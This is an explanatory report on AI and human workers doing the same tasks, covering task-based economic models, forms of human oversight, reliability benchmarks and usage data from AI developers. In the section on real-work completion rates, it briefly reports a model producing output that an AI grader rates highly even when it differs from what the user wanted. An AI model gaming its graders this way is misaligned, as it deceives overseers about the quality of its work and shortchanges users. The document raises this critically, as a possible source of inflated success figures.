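# AI and Human Workers on the Same Tasks: Reliability, Human Review and Accountability

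## Tasks, jobs and human oversight

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do many tasks that people are also paid to do, such as writing software, answering customers, reading medical scans and drafting contracts. Their error rates on such tasks are falling. Organisations that use these systems often have someone who reviews drafts before they go out, monitors the results, or at least knows how to switch the system off. This is called human oversight.

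The subject raises three questions. Will the set of tasks that both AI and people can do keep growing? How does this overlap affect people's roles and the accountability of those who check the AI's work and answer for its mistakes? When does AI work still need human review? Economists have studied a version of the first question for more than twenty years, usually starting by dividing jobs into tasks.

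### Jobs as bundles of tasks

A task is a unit of work with a recognisable result, such as a sorted inbox or a written reply. A job is a bundle of tasks. Machines rarely take over a whole job at once, so economists study the tasks within it. *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (Autor, 2013) gives the example of airport check-in. Machines took over printing boarding passes and assigning seats, while computers helped the remaining agents find other flights for stranded passengers. Within the same job, the technology replaced people in some tasks and made them more useful in another.

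Much of the change in workers' tasks happens within occupations, so job titles don't show it. Using American data on job tasks from 1960 to 1998, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) estimated in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* that shifts in tasks could explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers after 1970. They attributed almost half of that effect to changes within occupations whose names had stayed the same. Autor reports that changes within detailed occupations accounted for most of the shift in tasks in Germany between 1979 and 1999.

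### How the task-based model divides the work

The standard tool for this analysis is the task-based model, which represents all the tasks in an economy as points along a line. At each point, a person and a machine can get different amounts done in an hour. The cost of doing the task once is the hourly cost of the person or machine divided by its hourly output, and the task goes to whichever costs less.

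Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks At Work*, set out the current form of the model, with many groups of workers. With a single kind of worker, their rule comes down to this:

cost of task x = the smaller of w / h(x) and r / m(x)

Let w be the hourly wage, r the hourly price of the machine, and h(x) and m(x) what the person and the machine get done in an hour on task x. The machine does the task when its output relative to the person's, m(x) / h(x), is larger than its price relative to the wage, r / w. If the tasks are ordered from the machine's largest advantage in output to its smallest, the two ratios are equal at a single cut-off point. Machines do all the tasks before the cut-off, and people do the rest.

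The following example illustrates the rule with invented numbers. An electricity supplier's customer office has three tasks. A person costs $20 an hour, and machine time costs $40 an hour, including software and computing power.

| Task | Person, per hour | Machine, per hour | Cost each, by person | Cost each, by machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting messages | 100 | 2,000 | $0.20 | $0.02 |
| Writing replies | 10 | 80 | $2.00 | $0.50 |
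| Settling disputed bills | 4 | 6 | $5.00 | $6.67 |

The machine is better at all three tasks, but the office still gives the disputed bills to a person because the machine is only one and a half times as productive on that task and costs twice as much. Autor describes a real case in which Nissan used robots extensively in its Japanese car plants but far more sparingly in India, where the same robots were available but labour was cheap.

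Economists say that whoever gives up the least other work by doing a task has a comparative advantage in it, and is the right party to do it. Suppose the office has limited machine time. An hour of it spent on disputes settles 6 bills and leaves 80 replies unwritten. A person would need 8 hours to write those replies, and could have settled 32 bills in that time. The machine gives up more replies for each bill it settles than the person does, so the office gets more done with the machine on replies and the person on disputes, even though the machine is faster at both.

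This protection for human work depends on machine time being scarce. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith makes the argument conditional on limits that apply to AI but not to people, such as limits on computing power or on energy for data centres. If the price of machine time in the example falls to $24 an hour, the machine settles a dispute for $4, and a person can keep the task only by accepting $16 an hour. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) states more generally that people can remain cost-effective against a more capable AI if their wages reflect their relative productivity and the cost of computing, and if those wages are still better than their other options.

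Whether workers can become redundant depends on the model's assumptions. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that every group of workers has some tasks that no machine or other group can do, so no group in their model can become redundant. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, drops that assumption and supposes that computing power can do all economically valuable work. In his model, people may still keep some tasks that growth does not depend on, but labour's share of national income tends to zero. Comparative advantage is therefore a good argument that some tasks can stay with people, but a poor guide to which tasks or how many. The argument is also only about cost, and some people believe that certain tasks should stay with humans on moral grounds, whatever the cost.

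### Routine work and task encroachment

Economists used to define in advance which tasks machines could do. Autor and colleagues called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if people did not understand its rules well enough to write them down. The idea came from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell. This is usually called tacit knowledge. A good driver, for example, cannot turn the skill of driving into a list of instructions. The reasoning was that if nobody can state the rules, nobody can program them. The paper by Autor and colleagues gave driving through city traffic and reading a handwritten cheque as examples of work that computers could not do.

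The paper wisely limited its claim to computers "at present". Susskind (2017), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, collected later examples of automation. A limited driverless car appeared two years after the paper. A later article described taking restaurant orders as not easily automated, but in the same year two American chains announced 100,000 tablets on which customers could order and pay. Machines also learned to read handwriting and diagnose some diseases.

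Autor and Susskind explain what went wrong differently. Autor later argued that machines which learn from examples pick up the tacit rules that people follow but cannot state. On that view the distinction survives, but more tasks are routine than people had thought. Susskind argues that the distinction itself is no longer useful, because a machine need not follow human rules at all. The chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining some 200 million moves a second, which no human player does. A system for spotting skin cancer matched dermatologists by using patterns in 129,450 past cases, more than a doctor could review in a lifetime.

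Susskind's explanation fits these cases better, but it implies a problem for oversight. An expert can check reasoning that resembles their own by retracing it and looking for mistakes. If the machine reached its answer in a different way, the expert may have only the answer to judge.

Susskind (2023), in *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI*, calls the spread of machines into human tasks "task encroachment". It is gradual and persistent, and its direction is hard to predict. Newer models therefore have no fixed boundary between human and machine tasks, and productivity and cost determine the cut-off. In the electricity office, encroachment could be as undramatic as the machine settling 9 disputed bills an hour instead of 6. Its cost per bill would drop to $4.44, below the person's $5, and the machine would take over the last of the three tasks.

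People also gain tasks. Autor points out that new tasks usually go to workers first, because workers can improvise when something unfamiliar comes up, and that machines take over once someone has turned the work into a settled procedure. Checking what an AI has written is one of these new tasks, and under the model, machines could later take it over too.

### When one party drafts and the other checks

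The task-based model assigns each task to either a person or a machine, which leaves a gap that matters for oversight. In practice, the two often share a task, with an AI producing a draft and a person checking it.

Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is a simplification, but say the model's implications still hold if machines need human operators, as long as the operators' share of the task is small. Human review often takes up more than a small share. Suppose a clerk in the electricity office takes three minutes to read each reply that the machine writes. At $20 an hour, the clerk's time adds $1.00 to the machine's $0.50, so human labour makes up two-thirds of the cost of each reply.

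Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, build the check into the model. They treat production as a sequence of steps and allow three ways of doing each one. A person can do it by hand. An AI can do it and a person can verify the output, which they call augmentation. Or an AI can do it and pass the output straight to its next step with nobody looking, which they call automation. (In data on how people use AI the two words are looser: automation means handing over a whole task, and augmentation means working on it together with the AI.)

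The paper's example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. The AI might fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report as one chain, after which the data scientist checks only the report. Adding another step to the chain lowers the chance that the whole chain comes out right, but it doesn't add another check. Giving that step to a person breaks the chain and creates another point where someone has to verify the work or do it by hand. A firm can therefore save money by giving the AI a step that a person would do more cheaply if the step stood alone, so comparative advantage no longer determines who does each step.

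Demirer and colleagues find some evidence for this. In their data, steps done by AI are next to each other in a workflow far more often than by chance, and among similar steps, AI is more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it also does. They had to use a language model to generate the order of the steps for part of the analysis, but the clustering also appears in business processes that practitioners had ordered themselves.

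Handing an entire task to AI changes the work left for the person. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), workers who relied on AI for entire tasks moved from building things to reviewing and debugging what the AI had built, and they were 17.7% slower than people who worked without AI. Those who handed over single steps kept most of their usual workflow and were 24.3% faster. The tools dated from 2025, so the speeds have probably changed since, but the shift from building to checking seems less likely to depend on the particular tools.

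### Review, monitoring and the power to stop

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) defines human oversight broadly as at least one person supervising an AI system, usually with the authority to influence what it does. Jobs that fit this definition can involve very different daily work. For example, if the electricity office's AI now answers customers' messages, the one clerk responsible for the answers could spend the day in very different ways.

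Under human review, the AI drafts each reply, and the customer receives it only after the clerk has read it and pressed "send". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a person in this position to a gate, because the process produces no result without that person's contribution. Their definition concerns only cause and effect, so a clerk who presses "send" without reading the draft is still a gate, even though the clerk has not reviewed it.

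Under monitoring, the system sends replies without waiting for the clerk's approval. The clerk watches its overall behaviour, such as how many refunds it has promised today and how many customers have written back angry, and steps in when something looks wrong. Baum and Laux call this person a switch, someone who can redirect the process but is not needed for it to run. On the screen, a switch's role can look much like a gate's. For example, the system might hold each reply for ten minutes so that the clerk can cancel it. If the clerk goes to lunch, those replies still go out, whereas under an approval rule they would wait.

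Monitoring can also happen after the fact. The clerk might read a sample of last week's replies every Friday, as the tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* reviewed an AI's conversations with students and gave feedback on its answers. This can improve next week's replies, but customers will already have read the earlier ones.

Human oversight also includes the power to stop or correct the system. If the AI misreads a new tariff and starts promising refunds to everyone who asks, the clerk can override a single reply, or halt the system and pass the messages to colleagues. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires both powers for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people in charge must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure. These powers are of little use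 without monitoring, since the clerk has to notice the refund promises first. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as a loop in which a person monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do and intervenes. The person may also decide to do nothing.

Many writers use different terms for much the same ideas. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a person "in the loop" when they approve each decision, "on the loop" when they monitor and step in on exceptions, and "over the loop" when they set objectives and look at aggregate results. It recommends combining these roles according to the stakes. The office might let ordinary replies go out under monitoring and hold any refund above $500 for the clerk's approval.

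Such combinations matter more as offices move from systems that write replies to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own towards a goal someone has set. An agent might look up the account, change the tariff, issue the refund and write to the customer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of each action impossible by construction for agents that plan and act across a long task. That is probably right for approving every action, but the office can still require approval for a few chosen ones, such as the refund. The clerk who reviews the refund sees the end of a chain of steps, and the agent may have misread the tariff several steps earlier.

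## How close AI is to human reliability on work tasks

Whether the clerk in the electricity office needs to read every refund depends first on how often the agent gets refunds wrong. An audit measures this directly. A competent person who had no part in the work checks a sample, and the share they would send back is the error rate. Most published figures measure something close to the error rate instead: how long a task an AI can finish, how many of its answers experienced workers would accept, or how often experts prefer its work to another expert's.

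Data from November 2026 support both the claim that AI finishes tasks that take people a week and the claim that it succeeds four times in five only on tasks that take people about 15 minutes. Both can be roughly right because they refer to different tasks and different levels of reliability.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Human time is used here as a measure of difficulty, and the AI itself usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

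METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. An AI agent then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. To these results METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

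p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, p(t) the chance of success, h the 50% horizon, and b a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any reliability p:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, and b is 0.6, a realistic value for a strong model of early 2026.

| Required chance of success | Longest task |
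|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 1.6 hours |
| 90% | 25 minutes |
| 95% | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 27 seconds |

An employer can give AI two days of work at a time if a 50% success rate is acceptable, but almost none if 99% of tasks must succeed, assuming the formula still holds at that rate.

The curve may not hold at 99% reliability. METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% but not at 99%, because measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 27-second estimate also depends heavily on b, the steepness of the curve. Raising b from 0.6 to 0.9 roughly doubles the 80% horizon in the example, to 3.4 hours, but makes the 99% horizon 13 times as long, at almost 6 minutes. The 27-second estimate therefore comes mostly from the assumed shape of the curve.

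The shape of the logistic curve also causes problems within the measured range, because models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy and the curve leaves little room for such failures. In March 2026, METR tested this by recalculating Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon, the number most people quote, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results were strictly better.

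A larger problem is that the strongest models failed too few of the tasks. METR needs both failures and successes to estimate a model's horizon. The version of the test that it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Only 31 take people 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate from 12 hours to about 7. METR eventually labelled all measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable.

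In November 2026, METR released a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR had measured a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

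The older tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have answers that a program can score. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived and notes that few involve consequences for mistakes or dealing with other people. METR concedes much of this. In its follow-up work, success dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. The November update found similar limits. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

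A model with a 50% success rate may fail some tasks every time and others only sometimes. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm overseeing AI can learn not to give it the tasks it always fails, but past success is a weaker guide to the next output when results on the same task vary.

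### Ratings by experienced workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, covered a much wider range of work than software engineering and automatically scored tasks, which together make up a minority of office work. The researchers started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation does, and kept the tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They used GPT-5 to turn each task into short, self-contained cases, and had 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answer the cases in up to 700 words.

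People with at least six months' experience in the occupation each read five answers to the same case, without knowing that AI had written them. They scored each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept it without edits.

The study collected over 60,000 such ratings. Across all models, 60% of the answers were acceptable as they stood, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better than an average worker's. Acceptance rates ranged from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69% for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. On tasks of an hour and a half, the best available models' acceptance rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

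Longer tasks were only slightly harder, with the acceptance rate falling about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in task length. When Mertens and colleagues applied the same analysis to METR's original data, the slope was four times as steep. They concluded that errors in the estimated task lengths would have to be implausibly large to explain the gap. Their preferred explanation is that METR's tasks have fixed right answers, whereas much office work has many acceptable ones.

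A flat curve means that AI gets better at nearly everything at once, which the paper calls a rising tide. It also makes time horizons, the length of task that models can do at a given success rate such as 50% or 80%, a poor guide to reliability, because a slight rise in success makes them much longer. In this study, time horizons doubled every 2.7 months, while the success rate rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. The predicted time horizon at 80% success never exceeded about five minutes. Mertens and colleagues prefer the success rate as their measure of progress, and it is clearly more useful to someone deciding whether to check an AI's work.

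The paper also measures progress by how long the failure rate takes to halve, which was 2.2 to 2.8 years. Going from 30% failures to 1% takes almost five halvings, or 11 to 14 years. This estimate extends the halving times well beyond the data, since they describe the middle of a period of little more than a year. The paper's fitted model instead assumes that the odds of success (successes divided by failures) grow by about half each year. Moving from 70% to 99% success raises the odds from 2.3 to 99, which would take about 9 years at that pace. The paper projects near-perfect success rates at average-worker quality by 2035, but calls this a fast scenario because computing power may not keep growing as it has.

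The raters judged whether a manager would accept each finished answer. This is a looser check than an audit, because a manager can accept an answer that contains a mistake. The case description also contained all the necessary information, so no model had to search for a missing file or ask a colleague. However, the raters did not score any human answers on the same scale. Some of those would surely have fallen below 7 too, so the 30% failure rate does not measure the gap between AI and people.

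### Blind comparison with experts

GDPval, a test that OpenAI introduced in 2025, compares AI and human work on the same tasks. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 1,320 tasks from 44 mainly digital, well-paid occupations in nine sectors of the American economy. The tasks call for work products such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. An expert in the field sees the task and ranks two unlabelled deliverables, one from a model and one from a human professional.

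When OpenAI published the test, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied about 48% of its comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. A year later, the company had switched to an internal second version of the test, which Zvi Mowshowitz lists among the launch charts for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Because the test changed, the newer scores are not directly comparable with the 2025 figures, which are best read as a record of how models performed at the time.

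The public leaderboard for this kind of test reports both wins alone and wins plus ties. The second figure can exceed 50% even when the model loses more often than it wins. For example, a model that wins 30 comparisons out of 100, ties 25 and loses 45 scores 55% on wins plus ties, although the experts preferred the human's work 1.5 times as often as the model's.

A ranking also leaves out how bad the worse deliverable was. A spreadsheet that loses because its layout is clumsy counts the same as one that loses because it has the wrong total. Two deliverables can tie when neither is fit to send. GDPval is good evidence that AI can match professionals on well-specified work, which in 2023 it plainly could not do, but nobody can turn a win rate into an error rate without going back to the deliverables. (OpenAI also used GDPval to estimate the time saved once a person has reviewed the output.)

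### Completion rates on real work

All these tests use tasks created for testing, whereas OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports on assignments that the company's researchers gave to coding agents in the course of their work. Between March and October 2026, the share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

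The averages cover very different kinds of work. The rates in the table come from OpenAI's summary, except those for technical questions and for building environments, which come from the Russian technology site iXBT's (2026) account of the report.

| Type of task | Completed by agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
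| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models | 25% |

Agents did best at monitoring a process and reporting on it. They did badly at building environments for training and testing other models. METR similarly found that tests designed by models were not useful to its staff. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human work to correct.

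For the first report in the series, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded, and left out the cases in which the classifier was uncertain. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even where it differs from what the user wanted. If that is right, success rates based on an AI's judgement could be too high. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the September report had also needed at least one human intervention. Some failures, however, were probably caused by impossible or ambiguous requests.

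If the two October figures are placed at the middle of their time ranges, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, or slightly more, and an 80% horizon of roughly 16 minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam made a more careful estimate from OpenAI's data, allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and also found an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. He estimates about nine minutes for Google. Projections from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

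Part of that gap comes from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. METR's professionals were new to each task, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, while OpenAI's estimates concern work inside an organisation whose staff know the code. Someone familiar with a project can need a fraction of a newcomer's time, so the same work counts as a shorter task. Naam estimates this effect at up to tenfold, which still leaves a good part of the gap unexplained. The most likely explanation for the rest is that real assignments are messier than test tasks.

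The 2026 figures, however, suggest that the MIT projection, whose newest models date from August 2025, is too slow. At OpenAI, the odds of success on tasks of two to four hours nearly tripled in seven months, while in the MIT data they grew by half in a year. The table projects how long it would take to cut failures from 30% to 1% at each rate.

| Pace taken from | Failures keep halving at this rate | Odds of success keep growing at this rate |
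|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, models of 2024 and 2025 | 11 to 14 years | 9 years |
| OpenAI, March to October 2026 | 6 to 7 years | 2 years |

The lower row comes from one company and from the kind of work on which AI developers concentrate, so it can't be used as a forecast for office work in general. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the models as the models improved. Even so, the range of 2 to 14 years fairly reflects how much uncertainty the data leave. Nobody has yet observed the failure rate fall from 30% to 1%. It is still far above 1% in both data sets, and the last few percent may contain a different kind of mistake from those that models have already stopped making.

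### How errors compound over many steps

An agent that works for hours takes many steps, and a small error rate on each step can add up to a large one for the whole job. If an agent takes 20 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, and a single wrong step spoils the result, the job has an 82% chance of success (0.99^20). At 95% per step, the chance is 36%. For the whole job to succeed 99% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.95% of the time, or fail about once in 2,000.

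This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. Measured success falls much more slowly as tasks get longer. If a ten-hour task were ten one-hour tasks in a row, a model with 70% success at one hour would have 3% at ten hours. A METR curve with b at 0.6 gives 37%, and the slope that Mertens and colleagues at MIT found gives 64%. Agents can run a test, see that it fails and fix the cause, and a longer task often has more places where a flaw does no harm. But the 64% is probably too high for agents, because every model in the MIT study wrote one short answer, however long the task would have taken a person.

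Compounding matters most where a step takes effect immediately. A programmer's agent can rewrite a faulty function ten times before anyone sees it. But the electricity office's agent looks up the account, reads the tariff, works out the refund, pays it and writes to the customer. If it detects that it misread the tariff only when writing to the customer, it has already paid the refund. If each of the five steps is 99% reliable, about 5 customers in 100 get something wrong, while an office that had tested each step separately would have expected 1. The long chains that Demirer and colleagues describe, in which a person checks only the end, carry the same risk.

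### What human-level reliability means

An AI can be as reliable as the people it works beside without any of these figures reaching 100%, because people also make mistakes. METR's analysis mentions research on human reliability that puts the failure rate on trivial tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100. At the lower rate, a person who carries out 20 trivial steps without checking them gets all of them right about 90% of the time. An employer who requires 99% reliability from an AI on a long task may be setting a standard that no employee has met.

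A more sensible standard is human-level reliability, which means that an AI system makes errors on a given task no more often than the people who normally do it, and that its errors are no more serious. Both conditions are hard to apply.

The error rate requires a human baseline, and good baselines are rare. METR's data allow an attempt. People failed some of the tasks as well, so it is possible to fit a logistic curve to their results and find the length of task at which it crosses the AI's. Below that length the AI is the more reliable of the two, and above it the people are. If h and b describe the AI's curve, and h′ and b′ the human one, they cross at a task length t where

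log t = (b log h − b′ log h′) / (b − b′)

On METR's original set of tasks, the 50% horizon (the task length at which half of attempts succeed) was 98 minutes for people and 137 minutes for GPT-5. GPT-5 was more reliable than the people on tasks of up to about four and a half hours, but less reliable on longer ones because its success rate fell faster with task length. For Claude Opus 4.5, the success rate fell with length almost as it did for people. The formula for the length at which the model and people are equally reliable divides by the difference between the two slopes, which was close to zero, so it gave a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years.

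That number means only that the AI had caught up with these particular people on tasks of any practical length. It is doubtful that they represent competent employees. METR considers their reliability a weak baseline because they lacked the right incentives to persist. According to a review of METR's paper on the blog emptysqua.re, they earned extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. The AI had no time limit. An employee who needs nine hours for an eight-hour job finishes late but may still do the work correctly.

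The result is extremely sensitive to how motivated the people are. The human curve implies that people succeed on 22% of tasks that take 16 hours. If better motivated people would succeed on 50%, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 relative to them shrinks from 840,000 years to 36 minutes. This is the right comparison to make, and a firm could make it with its own staff, but METR's data cannot support it. Newer models have since moved well past both of these models, so a stronger human baseline would now be useful mainly for longer, messier work.

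How close AI comes to human reliability also depends on which people it is compared with. GDPval uses experienced professionals. The MIT scale uses an average worker, and about half of all workers perform below that level. In the electricity office, the realistic alternative to the AI might be a temporary clerk in their second week, or a reply that arrives nine days late.

An AI can match a human's error rate and still fall short of human reliability if its errors cost more. If a clerk and an AI each write 1,000 replies and get 30 wrong, both have an error rate of 3%. The clerk's mistakes might be wrong dates and missing attachments that cost $5 each to fix, or $150 in total. The AI might make 29 such mistakes and, in one other reply, promise a business customer a $2,000 refund that the office has to honour. Its errors would cost $2,145.

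An ordinary audit would probably not reveal this. If the office checks 100 of the AI's replies, it will find about three errors, as it would for the clerk, and nine times out of ten none of them will be the expensive kind. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 replies, the office has to read about 3,000.

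## Which tasks people and AI share today

Tests and audits measure what AI could do, not which tasks people give it. The companies that run the models have the fullest data on those tasks because they hold the usage records. The longest series is the Anthropic Economic Index, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published since February 2025.

### How the index sorts conversations

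For *Economic primitives*, the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its chat service and a million records from its API, the programming interface businesses use to build Claude into their own software. All of them came from one week in November 2025. An automated system matched each one to a task in O*NET, the catalogue that Mertens and colleagues used. For example, if a clerk pastes in an angry letter about a bill and asks for a reply, the conversation counts towards a customer service task.

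The chat sample covered more than 3,000 work tasks, but ten of them made up 24% of the conversations. The most common task was correcting errors in software, at 6% of chat conversations and a tenth of business records.

A match shows that AI did a task from an occupation, but not that a worker in that occupation asked for it. Only 46% of the chat conversations were for work, while 35% were personal and 19% were for coursework. Educational tasks were the second-largest group, and much of that was help with coursework, so a student revising for an exam can add to the count of teachers' tasks.

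Anthropic also has Claude sort the conversations by how the person and the AI work together.

| Pattern | What the person does | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, with little further exchange | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works through the task together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
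| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation |

These labels describe how someone produced the work and are a poor guide to whether anyone checked it. A clerk who asks the AI for a reply, reads it three times and sends it unchanged has automated the task by this definition. In validation, the AI checks the person's work. A task can also be fully automated and leave the AI almost nothing to decide, as in Anthropic's example of asking Claude to translate a paragraph into French.

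### How the split has moved

| Data from | Chat: augmentation | Chat: automation | Business API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | not measured |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | about 75% |
| February 2026 | slightly higher | about the same or lower | sharply lower |

The August figure for businesses comes from Claims Journal (2025). The descriptions in the last row come from *Learning curves*, the March 2026 edition, in which Anthropic (2026) analysed data from a week in February. The remaining chat conversations fitted neither category.

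The share of directive conversations, in which people hand over more of the task, rose from 27% to 39% in the seven months to August 2025, then fell to 32% by November. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory and file creation, encouraged people to work with Claude for longer, but it still thinks the underlying trend is towards automation. The chat figures are weak evidence of a trend in either direction, because there are only four data points and the classifier changed between two of them.

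These figures may also mislead because work moves between products. Suppose people use chat for 60 tasks that they do together with the AI and 40 that they hand over to it. If they move 20 of the 40 to a different product, augmentation in chat rises from 60% to 75%, although nobody has changed how they work. Something like this has happened with programming. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% in chat and rose by 14% in the API. This move cannot fully explain the November shift towards augmentation, which appeared across many kinds of work.

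The high automation rate among businesses needs similar caution, because each API record is a single request and its answer, which leaves little room for visible collaboration. An employee may well read the answer later in the company's own software, where Anthropic can't see it. Claude rated 67% of its chat conversations as successful, compared with 49% of the business records. Anthropic thinks chat users may do better because they can clarify and correct as they go.

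How much people delegate to AI seems to depend more on the product than on the model. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic compared ordinary conversations with sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, and rated each from 1 to 5 on how much it left the AI to decide. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two-thirds of that gap came from people leaving more to the AI on the same kinds of task. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so took a single prompt. A gap remained when both products ran on the same model. A firm can therefore change how its staff share work with AI by giving them a different tool.

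### How much of their work users think AI can do

The June edition also contains a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, whose answers Anthropic linked to their usage. Respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, now and in 12 months, using five bands from "almost none" to "nearly all". Close to six in ten chose a higher band for next year than for today. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within 12 months.

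These answers come only from Anthropic users, so they are not a forecast for the whole workforce. Anthropic invited a random sample of its users, some chose to reply, and it then excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the weeks it studied. About 30% of the respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which employ 4% of American workers. Managers made up 23%, against 7% of employment, and only 12% of respondents were women. Drivers, cooks and builders hardly appear. A representative sample would almost certainly give lower figures.

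Respondents with at least 15 years of experience put the share of work that AI can do about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year. Experienced workers may know about parts of the job that beginners haven't seen yet, or they may have been given the harder parts. People who delegated more to AI also gave higher estimates. They have seen more of what AI can finish alone, but people who already thought AI was capable would also delegate more. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgement and knowledge of the context.

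### OpenAI's records

OpenAI has published comparable data, though with different measures. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers ChatGPT and Codex, the company's agent for coding and other office work. Its main measure is the share of output tokens, the small units of text that a model generates.

| Group, June 2026 | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
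|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with company accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | almost all | 99.8% |

The two columns differ so much because an agent produces far more text than a chat does. Among OpenAI's business customers, most of the output comes from agents, even though most people don't use them.

Codex users mostly ask for finished work, such as a corrected program or a drafted document, while many ChatGPT users ask for information or advice. The share of personal Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. Each week, more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once. Nobody can read everything three agents do as they work, so these users must either check the results afterwards or watch for signs of trouble.

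People also use AI for work outside their own field. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from American ChatGPT users. Of the messages about a particular occupation's tasks, 43.5% concerned an occupation other than the user's own. For example, a business owner might review a contract, or a salesperson might analyse customer data that once went to an analyst. This makes the salesperson more independent, but the analyst would have been better able to notice a mistake.

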